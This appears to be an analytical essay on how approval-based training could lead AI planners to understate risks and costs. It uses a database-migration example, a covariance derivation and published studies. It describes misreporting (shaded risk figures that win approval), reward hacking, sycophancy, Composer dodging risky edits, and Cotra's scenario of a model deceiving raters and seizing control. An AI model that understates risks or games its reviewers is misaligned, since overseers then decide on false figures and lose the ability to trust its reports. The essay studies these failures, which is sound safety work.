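# Approval-based training as an incentive for AI planners to understate risk and cost

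## How a reviewer's approval of an AI plan becomes a training reward

Approval-based training means training an AI system on whether people or other AI systems accept what it proposes, such as a chat answer, a line of code, or a plan. AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and operate other software, often write a plan before they start a long task and then wait for someone to accept it.

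A plan consists of a list of steps and a *risk and cost statement*. The statement, often only a few lines long, covers what could go wrong, how likely that is, and how much time, money or computing power the work will use. The *planner*, the AI system being trained, proposes the plan, and the *reviewer*, a person or model, approves or rejects it, usually before anyone carries it out. The planner usually writes both parts, so the reviewer judges the plan partly from the planner's own account of it.

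Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server. The planner proposes to copy the data, which takes a day, then point the company's shop software at the new server and wipe the old one. Orders that come in during the copying can be lost. The true chance of losing that day's orders is 10%, and the planner has evidence for that figure, such as a trial copy and the old server's logs. A plan that puts the risk at 1%, or that describes the copying and never mentions the orders, contains an *understatement*. An understatement is a risk or cost that a plan omits or states as lower than the evidence available to the planner supports, whether or not the planner meant to mislead.

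The example is invented, but in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit did delete a live production database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the loss to a configuration that let the agent write to production systems during a development task. The fault was in the agent's permissions, not in a misleading plan.

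### What the reviewer sees

Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, describe a well-documented approval screen from a chemistry laboratory. They connected a language-model agent to an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies what is in it. The agent had to find out which of six oxidant systems produced the most of an orange dye compound, using samples in 28 small wells on a plate. Before the agent could start, the researcher had to choose Approve or Deny in a panel in the chat window. The panel listed the wells the agent could sample, the objective, the maximum number of injections into the instrument, and the measurement method. The agent had written the objective from the researcher's message, so the researcher was approving the agent's wording of the researcher's own aim. If the plan was approved, the agent worked within those limits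 without further approval. If it was denied, the agent could revise the plan and ask again.

This card has a cost figure, the injection budget, but no line for risk. Unusually, software enforces the cost figure by refusing any injection beyond the budget, so the number is more a ceiling than a forecast, and a budget set too low would simply end the campaign early. No similar limit applies to risk. Liu and colleagues state that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a chemical-safety agent to assess this before the approval step. The 10% in the database plan is a forecast, because software can stop an agent from spending more than it quoted but cannot hold the migration to a stated probability.

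Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 commercial agents in production asked users to approve individual operations as of April 2026. Approving one command is a much smaller decision than approving a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans and only 3% of its permission prompts. Habit seems to explain much of the low rejection rate for prompts. When a research vendor inserted one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6% of them caught it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default reviewer of individual actions for most subscribers.

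The gap between the 39% and 3% rejection rates matters for training as well as for safety, because a model learns very little from decisions that almost always come out the same way. By the standard measure of information, a yes-or-no decision carries up to 0.96 bits at a 39% rejection rate, compared with 0.19 bits at 3%. Plan reviews would therefore be more informative for a developer who wanted to train on approvals. Anthropic does not say that it uses either kind of decision as reward.

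In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) proposed that advanced AI systems ask a human before any consequential action, and that the human understand the rationale, costs and benefits. The AI might have to teach the person the background and even quiz them on it. This would prevent much reflexive approval, but it would also make the reviewer more dependent on explanations from the system under review.

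### Reinforcement learning, RLHF and reward models

A language model gives every possible output some probability. Seen as a rule that assigns those probabilities, the model is a *policy*. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, each output receives a number, the *reward*, and an algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable and low-scoring ones less. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives essentially this account of how the company trains ChatGPT, with rewards from several sources added together. In a common family of methods, policy gradients, the direction of the adjustment is

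$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

where $s$ is the request, $a$ the output, $R$ its reward, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $J$ the average reward that training tries to raise.

The formula includes the reviewer's score but not the reasons behind it. If a reviewer approves the database plan and the approval counts as reward, the algorithm makes the whole text a little more probable, including the steps, layout, tone and risk figure. Over many plans, these changes tend to cancel out for features that had no bearing on approval and accumulate for features that influenced it, whether or not the developer meant to reward them.

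*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model with rewards based on people's judgments. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually collect a limited set of ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use this *reward model*'s scores as the reward. In the most common version, a rater picks the better of two outputs, and the reward model learns a score $r$ for each output such that the probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If raters never notice when a plan leaves out a risk, the reward model has no basis for giving that plan a lower score.

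### Three routes from approval to reward

**Approval is the reward.** The clearest public case is Cursor Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that suggests the programmer's next edit. The user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an account from September 2025, explain the scheme with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

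$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so it pays to show a suggestion exactly when $p$ is above 25%. The production version also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

With the same numbers, the database plan would earn 0.75 if approved and −0.25 if rejected, before anyone had copied a record. The reward would not depend on whether the orders survive. Such a scheme can also be simple to build. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, from the RLinf training framework's developers, describes a small change to an open-source coding plugin that makes it report an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when ten seconds pass or the user edits something else. That report is used directly as the reward, without a reward model.

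A developer can use past plans and the reviewers' decisions on them to train a reward model, which predicts whether a reviewer would approve a plan. The developer then trains the planner on those predictions, so the planner can write thousands of migration plans that no reviewer ever reads. The reward for each plan is its predicted approval, which adds the reward model's mistakes to the reviewers' own.

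A system can predict whether users will accept its suggestions without being trained on that prediction. Jackson and colleagues recount that GitHub's coding assistant Copilot used a simple statistical model with 11 inputs to score each suggestion and hid those that scored below 15%. Their best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Filtering suggestions this way doesn't change the underlying model, but using the same score in training would make it a reward.

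**Approval decides which plans can earn anything.** A developer may reward only results: did the migration work, did the orders survive? Approval then seems to drop out of the reward, but a plan that the reviewer rejects never runs and so never earns a result. Let a clean migration earn 1, a lost day of orders earn $-L$, and a rejected plan earn 0. If the reviewer approves with probability $q$, the expected reward for the database plan is

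$$q\,(0.9 - 0.1L)$$

With $L = 4$, that comes to $0.5q$. The result determines how much reward an approved plan receives, but a plan must be approved to receive any, so the planner still gains from anything that raises $q$. Training algorithms commonly compare each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same task. When that average is positive, a rejected plan's reward of zero makes the planner less likely to produce that plan's text again.

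The pressure can also reverse. If $L$ is greater than 9, the bracket is negative and the planner does better when its plan does not run. Cursor had a related problem with Composer, its coding agent. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the team changed the reward. In the laboratory described above, nothing can run until someone clicks Approve either, but that click only grants permission and is not used for training.

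### Why some researchers want approval as the reward

Approval appeals to developers mostly because it is cheap and quick to collect, but there is also a safety argument for it. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which take whichever action they expect their overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. He contrasted them with agents that pursue a goal out in the world, where a small mistake in the goal could set the agent against the people trying to fix it. An approval-directed agent should accept correction if its overseer approves of correction. However, it will pass over good actions whose merits the overseer cannot see.

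Deceiving the overseer ought to score badly as well, since an overseer who considered the plan to deceive would disapprove of it. Steven Byrnes discussed this part of the idea in March 2026, in a post for readers who, like him, doubt the training methods that Christiano attached to it. He compares it to a person who takes pride in being honest because someone they admire values honesty. This person doesn't want to win their role model's admiration by a trick, because they imagine the role model already disapproving of the trick. Byrnes leaves open whether anyone can build this into an AI system.

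A click approving a written plan is a much cruder signal than either of them has in mind. Christiano's agent works from what the overseer would think on reflection, while the click records what the reviewer thought after reading text that the planner supplied. The proposal also needs an overseer who knows what the agent knows. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* calls this a serious challenge, because if many strategies look good to the overseer and some of them are bad, the agent may pick a bad one. A reviewer who has never heard about the 10% is in that position.

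### What developers have disclosed

Cursor has been the most open about training on users' reactions. Its Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 the company took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. By March 2026 Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer and could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In tests on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These users were reacting to code they already had, so their reactions are closer to a judgment of results than to approval of a plan.

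In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's reward. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It does not say whether it used the ratings directly as reward or first trained a reward model on them.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that training on user feedback improved results on five internal coding benchmarks, including a gain of 13.3 percentage points on one of them. The team considers this feedback relatively hard to game because users judge by actual usefulness. I expect that to hold for code somebody has run, but it offers little reassurance about a migration plan that hasn't been carried out, because users haven't yet seen whether it is useful.

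All of this concerns code and chat answers. No developer has publicly described training a product on reviewers' approval of plans, or of the risk and cost statements in them. Companies publish little about their rewards, so this is weak evidence about whether any of them does it. They do have the means. Claude Code users accept and reject plans every day, and Cursor has shown that a company can turn such decisions into a new model within hours.

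In the nearest published case, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. They took research goals from published papers, along with a list of ten features that a sound plan for each goal should have. The reviewer was a frozen copy of the original model, which checked each new plan against that list. It also checked the passages relevant to each feature against seven general guidelines, including "No overlooked flaws" and "Cost and effort efficient". A feature counted only if the reviewer found no violation, and the share of features that counted was the main part of the reward.

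Nobody ran any of the experiments during training, so the reward depended only on the text of the plans. In the main human test, machine-learning experts also judged plans only by reading them. They spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. Those plans may well be better, but a grader that reads only the plan can't penalise a flaw or a hidden cost that it can't detect from the text. The reward also made plans much longer early on, because a longer plan touches more of the listed features and model graders tend to favour length. Goel and colleagues responded by setting a strict limit on the length of the final plan and penalising plans that exceeded it.

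## The argument that rewarding approval produces understated plans

Training a planner on approval can lower the risks and costs stated in its plans without making the plans safer or cheaper. The argument that this will happen has five premises.

1. A reviewer's approval depends on the risk and cost statement as well as on the steps of the plan.
2. A lower stated risk or cost makes approval more likely.
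3. The reviewer cannot fully check the statement.
4. Changing the words is easier than improving the plan.
5. Training makes outputs that earned reward more likely, along with whatever features those outputs share.

When all five conditions hold, the average stated risk drifts below what the planner's evidence supports, whether or not the planner intends it. Nobody has published measurements of this drift for plans. The evidence below comes from chat answers and arithmetic problems, and the database figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

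### Why a lower figure wins approval

A planner gains nothing by understating risk if the reviewer approves everything or reads only the steps. Claude Code users come close to approving everything when they review single commands. They reject plans far more often, but that doesn't show whether a risk figure ever changed a decision. A developer could find out by changing only the risk figure in a plan and asking for a second decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, ran a similar test on a reward model for chat answers. They deleted the headers, bold type and list markers from 18,537 answers and changed nothing else. The average score fell by 0.485 standard deviations. If formatting can move a score that far, a sentence about losing a day of orders probably can too.

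Reviewers presumably prefer a low risk to a high one, but they also like candour. A migration plan that lists no risks looks careless, and the grader in Goel and colleagues' experiment checked plans for overlooked flaws. A planner might therefore win more approval by mentioning the lost orders than by omitting them, so training on approval could encourage disclosure.

A reviewer can reward a plan for mentioning a risk without being able to judge the size of that risk. A plan that admits to a 1% chance of losing orders gets credit for candour and most of the credit for being safe, even if the true chance is higher. A planner can also appear candid by disclosing the risks that least reduce approval, such as ten minutes of slow page loads. How graders react to an admitted drawback needs to be tested, and may differ between people and models.

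### What a reviewer can check

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, made the general case that human feedback rewards looking good. She imagines a company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide mix of tasks, with people supplying many of the scores. People make systematic errors when they judge, so on some tasks Alex earns more reward by exploiting these errors than by doing what the raters want. Her examples of ways to earn reward include winning games and proving theorems, but also telling people what they want to hear and making them think Alex did a better job than it did. One of the tasks is business advice, which raters might score partly on how promising the ideas sound and partly on how things go when someone follows them. Scoring how promising an idea sounds is very close to approving a plan.

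The errors matter because they are systematic. Random mistakes would average out over thousands of plans, and biases that differ from one reviewer to the next might too. In the essay's appendices, Cotra considers whether a diverse enough set of raters would cancel out each other's errors. She replies that a capable model can pick up cues about who is rating it, and that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone. A low risk figure probably does too, since few reviewers would favor a migration for being more likely to lose orders.

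Cotra thinks that better-informed raters and a rule that the model must justify its claims would both reduce the incentive without removing it. Even the best raters the company can employ have blind spots, and Alex can learn them. She imagines the Catholic Church of the 1400s training a model with the brightest scholars of the age as raters, and doubts that complete honesty would have earned the most reward. Requiring a justification works well for a mathematical proof, which is easy to check, but in economics or policy the evidence often supports several conclusions, and persuasive arguments can still be wrong.

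Risk forecasts, like economic forecasts, are hard to check against a single outcome. If a migration goes ahead and the company loses a day of orders, the reviewer learns little about whether the forecast was accurate, because such a loss is only twice as likely at a true risk of 10% as at 5%.

Cotra's conclusion goes much further than this section's argument requires. She expects a capable model to understand its own training and to deceive raters knowingly when that increases its reward. If the company takes only basic precautions, she thinks the model will more likely than not end up taking control from people. A planner can drift towards low estimates of risk and cost without doing any of this. Someone who rejects her forecast of takeover can still accept that human ratings reward work that looks better than it is.

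### Whether words are easier to change than plans

To make the migration safer, the planner must find a way to catch orders that arrive during the copying, which takes engineering knowledge and perhaps another day of work. Changing the stated risk from 10% to 5% is easier because the planner only has to edit the number.

A very capable planner might find the better plan almost as easily, though, and a planner with honest habits might never write 5% at all. Training can only reinforce what the planner produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, argues that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of reward hacking (getting high reward in ways the designers did not want) because they never tried them.

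This is a good objection to predictions of elaborate deception, which a model might never stumble on, but a weaker one to predictions of understated risk figures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an honest planner may write 10% on one attempt and 7% on the next from the same evidence. Training can reinforce some of these figures over others without the model having to discover a new tactic. A better measure than ease is therefore how often low figures and safer plans appear among the plans the model already writes.

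### What training does to the stated risk

Take a single request, such as the database migration, and let the planner write many versions of the plan. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the starting probability of version $y$ and $A(y)$ for the chance that the reviewer approves it. Suppose that training reweights the versions in proportion to $\exp(\beta A)$:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta A(y)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta A(y)}$$

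Here $\beta$ measures how far training has pushed the planner towards approval. It is zero at the start, and $Z$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\beta(y)}{d\beta} = \pi_\beta(y)\,\bigl(A(y) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[A]\bigr)$$

so a version gains probability when its approval rate is above the current average and loses probability when it is below. Now let $m(y)$ be any feature of a plan that has a number, such as its stated risk or its length. Multiplying both sides by $m(y)$ and adding up over all versions gives the rate at which the feature's average changes:

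$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[m]}{d\beta} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[mA] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[m]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[A] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(m, A)$$

The covariance is positive when the feature and approval rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. Understatement can be measured as the risk that the evidence supports minus the risk that the plan states. Rewarding approval increases understatement whenever the two covary positively. The derivation makes no reference to the planner's beliefs or intentions, or to the truth about the migration.

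Suppose the planner writes the same steps every time but states the risk as 15%, 10% or 5%, equally often. The true risk is 10%, so its statements start out right on average. Reviewers approve the three versions 40%, 60% and 80% of the time.

| Stated risk | Approval rate | Share at the start | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% | 33.3% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 60% | 33.3% | 24.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 33.3% | 66.5% |

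At the start the covariance between stated risk, in percentage points, and approval is

$$\frac{(5)(-0.2) + (0)(0) + (-5)(0.2)}{3} \approx -0.67$$

so the mean stated risk begins to fall by two-thirds of a point for each unit of $\beta$. The fall slows as the 5% version crowds out the others. By $\beta = 5$ the mean has gone from 10% to about 7.1%, and by $\beta = 10$ to about 5.7%. It cannot drop below 5%, because this planner never writes anything lower.

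The true risk stays at 10% because the steps never changed. The approval rate, however, has climbed from 60% to 71.5% at $\beta = 5$, which a developer might well take for progress. Because the company now runs more of the migrations that the planner proposes, it loses a day of orders about seven times per 100 proposals instead of six.

The same argument applies when a plan leaves out a risk. Let $m$ be 1 if the plan never mentions the orders and 0 if it does. If half the plans initially have $m = 1$, and reviewers approve 80% of those and 60% of the others, then at $\beta = 5$ about 73% of plans have $m = 1$.

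### How closely real training follows the formula

Biologists call this result the Price equation, after George Price, who published it in 1970 to describe natural selection. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to learning algorithms and stresses that its general form is only notation for change. It holds regardless of what is changing or why, so it is very hard to dispute, but it yields no predictions without an assumption about how training reweights outputs. The assumption here is the factor $\exp(\beta A)$.

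Training can strengthen features that accompany a high reward without causing it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers, and put another person's suggested answer in front of each question. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every *wrong* suggestion in the later test. When the suggestions were right only 10% or 25% of the time, the models did not. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so agreeing with it brings no extra reward on average.

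The reward did not include agreement, but agreement became more common because it was correlated with being right. Soubki and colleagues added up the covariances over all of training, and the total was within about three percentage points of the change they measured directly. They describe this as accounting rather than forecasting because the calculation requires the model's probabilities from after each training step.

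Wang, Zhang and colleagues built reward models that scored features such as headers and lists higher or lower than the original reward model did. Before training began, they used covariances to predict how a language model would change under each one. Over 54 training runs, all 20 changes for which the forecast had a consistent direction went in that direction. The forecast explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length after 200 steps.

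The initial covariance was less successful at predicting the gap between the reward model's score and the scores of stronger judges. Early in training, it ranked the altered reward models almost perfectly by how much each would change this gap, but by step 200 the ranking had largely reversed. The initial covariance is therefore decent at predicting which way a feature will move but poor at predicting the overall result of training. The database example also keeps the approval rates fixed, whereas real reviewers may change their minds after a few bad migrations.

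The exponential factor is an idealisation that describes the best possible policy when the developer also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with $\beta$ equal to one divided by the weight of that penalty. In the experiments with headers and lists, this gave a $\beta$ of 200. The coefficients that best fitted the actual changes after 200 steps were between 41 and 49, so the models moved in the predicted direction but not nearly as far.

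*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that when a policy mixes several fixed behaviours, ordinary gradient training only resembles exponential reweighting, because it adjusts each behaviour by an amount that depends on how common that behaviour already is. Rare behaviours gain more slowly, so a planner that very rarely understates a risk could stay that way for a long time. For the three equally common risk statements, ordinary gradient training would start in the same direction as exponential reweighting, but at a third of the speed. Natural gradient ascent removes the dependence on how common a behaviour is.

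### When the same pressure makes plans safer

Reviewers also favor plans that really are safer. A version of the migration that pauses the shop for ten minutes at the end of the copying can truthfully state a lower risk, so reviewers will prefer it and training will make it more common too. The same is true of a plan that finds a cheaper way to copy the data.

To compare the two effects, write the stated risk as $m = t - u$, where $t$ is the risk that the evidence supports and $u$ is the understatement. In the example, each extra percentage point of stated risk lowers the approval rate by 0.04, whatever the reason for it. If $t$ and $u$ vary independently across the planner's versions, then

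$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[t]}{d\beta} = -0.04\,\mathrm{Var}(t), \qquad \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{d\beta} = 0.04\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Approval-based training can lower the risk stated in plans by favoring safer plans or by favoring understatement. The larger effect depends on whether the plans' actual risk or the error in the planner's statements varies more. Most of the reduction is real if the plans differ a lot in actual risk and the statements stay close to the evidence, but most of it is only in the wording if the planner proposes much the same steps each time and its figures vary.

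Suppose the steps now vary as well, so that the true risk is 8%, 10% or 12% with equal probability, while the stated risk is 5 points too high, accurate or 5 points too low. At $\beta = 5$, the average true risk falls from 10% to 9.5%, and the average understatement grows from zero to 2.9 points. The average stated risk therefore falls by 3.4 points, but the true risk falls by only about half a point. If the true risk instead varied by 5 points either way and the error in the stated risk by 2, the true risk would account for about 2.9 points of the same drop.

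Developers can strengthen the useful effect by helping the planner produce plans that differ in substance and by tying its figures to evidence. It also helps if the reviewer can check part of the plan. If the reviewer notices the gap in the copying step, for example, the real risk lowers approval even when the statement hides it. If the reviewer catches understatements often enough and rejects the plans that contain them, understating lowers approval on average, and training makes it rarer.

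Even with partial checking, approval is still an imperfect substitute for what the company wants. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They show that a designer usually can't get an unhackable reward just by leaving terms out of the true reward or ignoring fine distinctions.

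The planner can clearly hack the reviewer's approval of the migration plan by stating the risk of losing a day of orders as 5% instead of 10%. If a 10% risk is too high for the company to accept, winning approval this way makes the company worse off. If the migration is worth a 10% risk, the reviewer who believed 5% still made the right decision, but the false figure can do damage because a team that expects 5% may not keep a separate log of incoming orders.

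### Whether the planner has to want approval

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, in the training methods he considers, reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. He objects to the common view that a trained system wants reward and acts to get it. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. This reinforces the thoughts that led to the meal, which were about friends, wallets and pizza shops. Similarly, an AI rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin has probably been attending to the rubbish, so it becomes better at dealing with rubbish.

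Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Selection for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies reward.

The covariance argument for understatement starts from the same picture of training as Turner's essay. Plans with lower risk figures are approved more often, so training strengthens whatever produced those figures, even if the planner was thinking only about databases when it put the risk at 5%. If the argument assumed that the planner wants approval and lies to get it, Turner's essay would be a serious problem for it.

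His point matters more for behaviour after training. A planner that has only learned to write low estimates will keep writing them for a new reviewer who values candour, and in plans that nobody reviews, while one that pursues approval will adjust to the new reviewer. *The behavioral selection model* allows for both, since any internal pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A pursuit of reward, a hidden long-term goal and a collection of narrow habits could all produce the same plans during training, so a developer can't tell from a record of approvals which one the planner has.

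Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misbehaviour in current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles an effort to do well in training and evaluations. In his follow-up essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner agrees that models often find unintended ways to satisfy a task, but distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, which was the subject of his original claim. Understating a risk would count as an unintended way to satisfy the task. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

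Turner has also argued against building any AI whose goal is to produce plans that an evaluator rates highly. Some of the highest-rated plans will fool the evaluator, so an AI with this goal has a reason to look for them. He compares a child who cares about working hard with a child who cares about his mother *judging* that he works hard. Only the second child gains by misleading her. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an AI as capable as the one proposing the plans.

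This is a strong objection to Christiano's proposed approval-directed agents, which Turner names as a target. Turner explicitly excludes the use of ratings as a training signal from his objection, since a planner trained that way need not end up caring about ratings. One reply is that developers still have to instil the better goal, and their mistakes can affect what the planner learns. A trainer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones may teach an AI to value pictures. Reviewers who approve the migration because it claims a 5% risk may likewise teach a planner that a good plan is one that claims a 5% risk. Such a planner wouldn't look for other weaknesses in its reviewers, so it would be less dangerous than the AI Turner warns about, but its risk figures would still be wrong.

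### Figures too good to believe

If the planner claims a 1% risk for a migration with an obvious gap, an experienced reviewer may trust the whole plan less. Suppose the planner initially writes a fourth version, which states 1%, as often as each of the other three, and reviewers approve it only 30% of the time. At $\beta = 5$, that version's share falls from 25% to about 5%. The mean stated risk still falls, from 7.75% to 6.8%, and approaches 5% with more training.

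Disbelief therefore keeps the planner from lowering the figure further, but doesn't make it accurate. The planner learns to give whichever figure gets the most approval, which depends on what reviewers already believe about migrations. If they knew the usual risk was about 10% and distrusted anything much lower, the accurate figure would get the most approval. If they wrongly expected 20% and distrusted anything below 15%, the planner would learn to overstate the risk. Reviewers are most likely to know the usual risk for routine work with a long record, and much less likely to know it for a kind of plan that nobody has tried before. Some reviewers may also mark down every claim they can't check, which could change which figure gets the most approval.

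Skepticism helps reviewers even less when a plan leaves something out. They can doubt a figure of 1%, but they have to think of the lost orders themselves if the plan omits them.

### An accurate statement and a bad plan

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, asks what would happen if developers solved deception completely and people approved every plan with an honest account of its consequences. He thinks training on approval could still produce bad plans, because people approve things they later regret, as King Midas did when he sincerely wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. True statements in a well-chosen order can persuade people of a great deal, and an AI that training has selected for being convincing can produce them without any manipulative thoughts.

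Steiner also considers plans that leave the important choices for later, for example by having the AI learn more and then use some procedure to decide what to do. A person can honestly endorse the first step and end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. He concedes that nobody in AI safety proposes to solve deception and then simply maximise approval. He is criticising the feeling that all will be well as long as people have the final say.

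The migration plan could also go wrong this way. Suppose the planner proposes deleting customer accounts that have been idle for ten months, which would cut the copying time from a day to half a day. It states this clearly, gives accurate figures for risk and cost, and mentions that some of these customers shop only at Christmas. The reviewer approves the plan because it saves time, but regrets the decision in December.

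This plan contains no understatement as defined here, but the covariance formula still applies, because the feature $m$ can be any quantity, including how much the reviewer will regret the decision. If tempting plans win more approval than duller ones that people would be happier with later, training makes the tempting plans more common. A better statement of risk and cost would not have saved those accounts, since the reviewer had read about the Christmas customers and approved the plan anyway.

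## Error, selection and misrepresentation as sources of low estimates

Suppose a company approves fifty database migrations in a year, and most of them cost more than their plans stated. Training the planner on approval could produce that record, but poor forecasting could too. The same record could also appear if the planner's forecasts are right on average but the company keeps approving the plans whose figures happen to be too low.

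On paper, it is possible to separate these causes exactly. Let $s$ be the cost that a plan states and $c$ what the work costs if somebody carries it out as written. Picture two planners that start as the same model and get the same training, except that only one of them earns reward for approval. Write $E_1$ for an average over every plan that the approval-trained planner proposes, $E_0$ for the same average over its twin's plans, and $A$ for the event that the reviewer approves. Then

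$$E_1[c-s \mid A] = \underbrace{E_0[c-s]}_{\text{error}} + \underbrace{E_1[c-s]-E_0[c-s]}_{\text{shading}} + \underbrace{E_1[c-s \mid A]-E_1[c-s]}_{\text{selection}}$$

*Error* is the gap between real and stated cost that also appears in the twin's plans. *Shading*, the counterpart of misrepresentation by a human planner, is the amount the approval reward adds to that gap across all proposals. *Selection* is the additional gap in the plans the reviewer approves. Suppose every job really costs \$100,000. The twin's plans state \$95,000 on average, the approval-trained planner's plans state \$88,000, and the ones the reviewer approves state \$80,000. Of the \$20,000 overrun, \$5,000 is error, \$7,000 is shading and \$8,000 is selection.

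A company that looks only at finished projects sees only the \$20,000. To measure selection, it has to find out what the rejected plans would have cost, for instance by running a random sample of them on a copy of the system. To measure shading, it needs the twin or, failing that, a saved copy of the planner from before approval training began. An easier way to look for shading is to compare the errors in figures that reviewers check with the errors in figures they ignore. If reviewers care about staff hours but never look at the electricity bill, approval puts no pressure on the electricity figure, so shading should show up mainly in the hours, whereas ordinary forecasting error doesn't depend on which figures reviewers check.

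### Agents that misjudge their own costs

Language-model agents forecast their own resource use poorly and mostly underestimate it. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each model first worked through a task with no budget limit while the researchers logged what it used. The researchers then replayed the log to the same model, stopping after each step to ask how much more it would need. The model had to give a range or declare that it could no longer finish within the budget. Because the run was already over, the researchers could check every answer against what the model went on to use, and the forecasting used none of the budget.

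The study tested models' forecasts in four environments. Three measured cost in tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. These were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that take several searches to answer, and real bug reports from software projects. The fourth was a simulated warehouse business, built on a real distributor's sales data, where the model had to forecast dollars, weeks and storage space. In all 20 pairings of model and environment, the forecasts were too low more often than too high. On successful tasks, the forecast ranges contained the true figure about half the time at best, and never at worst. On failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

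The models made most of these forecasts partway through the work, whereas a planner gives its estimate at the start. A pilot study by Lin and colleagues is closer to planning. Before acting in the puzzle or the search task, each of the five models gave a single figure for the tokens it would use, and all five guessed low more often than high on both tasks.

Some of this looks like a skill that the models lack and can partly learn. When the researchers trained a small model to forecast its budget in the puzzle, the share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%. But the skill transferred poorly, and models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another.

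Honest forecasts can also be low because costs are skewed, with a few cases far above the rest. Suppose the migration usually takes one day, but one time in ten it takes five. The average is 1.4 days, so a planner that always gives the most likely figure, one day, will underestimate on average. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found this pattern in Swedish road and rail planning. Between a project's first appearance in the national plan and its readiness for construction, the most common change in estimated cost was close to zero, but the average was a rise of almost 60%, because a minority of projects became far more expensive. Eliasson concludes that early estimates seem to reflect the most likely cost. Token use may well be skewed in the same way, though Lin and colleagues did not test for it.

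Agents also overestimate their chance of success, and so understate the risk of failure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks and asked each to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. Before the work began, when it could read the code but not run it, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99%, but it solved only 22% of the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, asked to judge finished work, gave an average of 73% against a true success rate of 35%.

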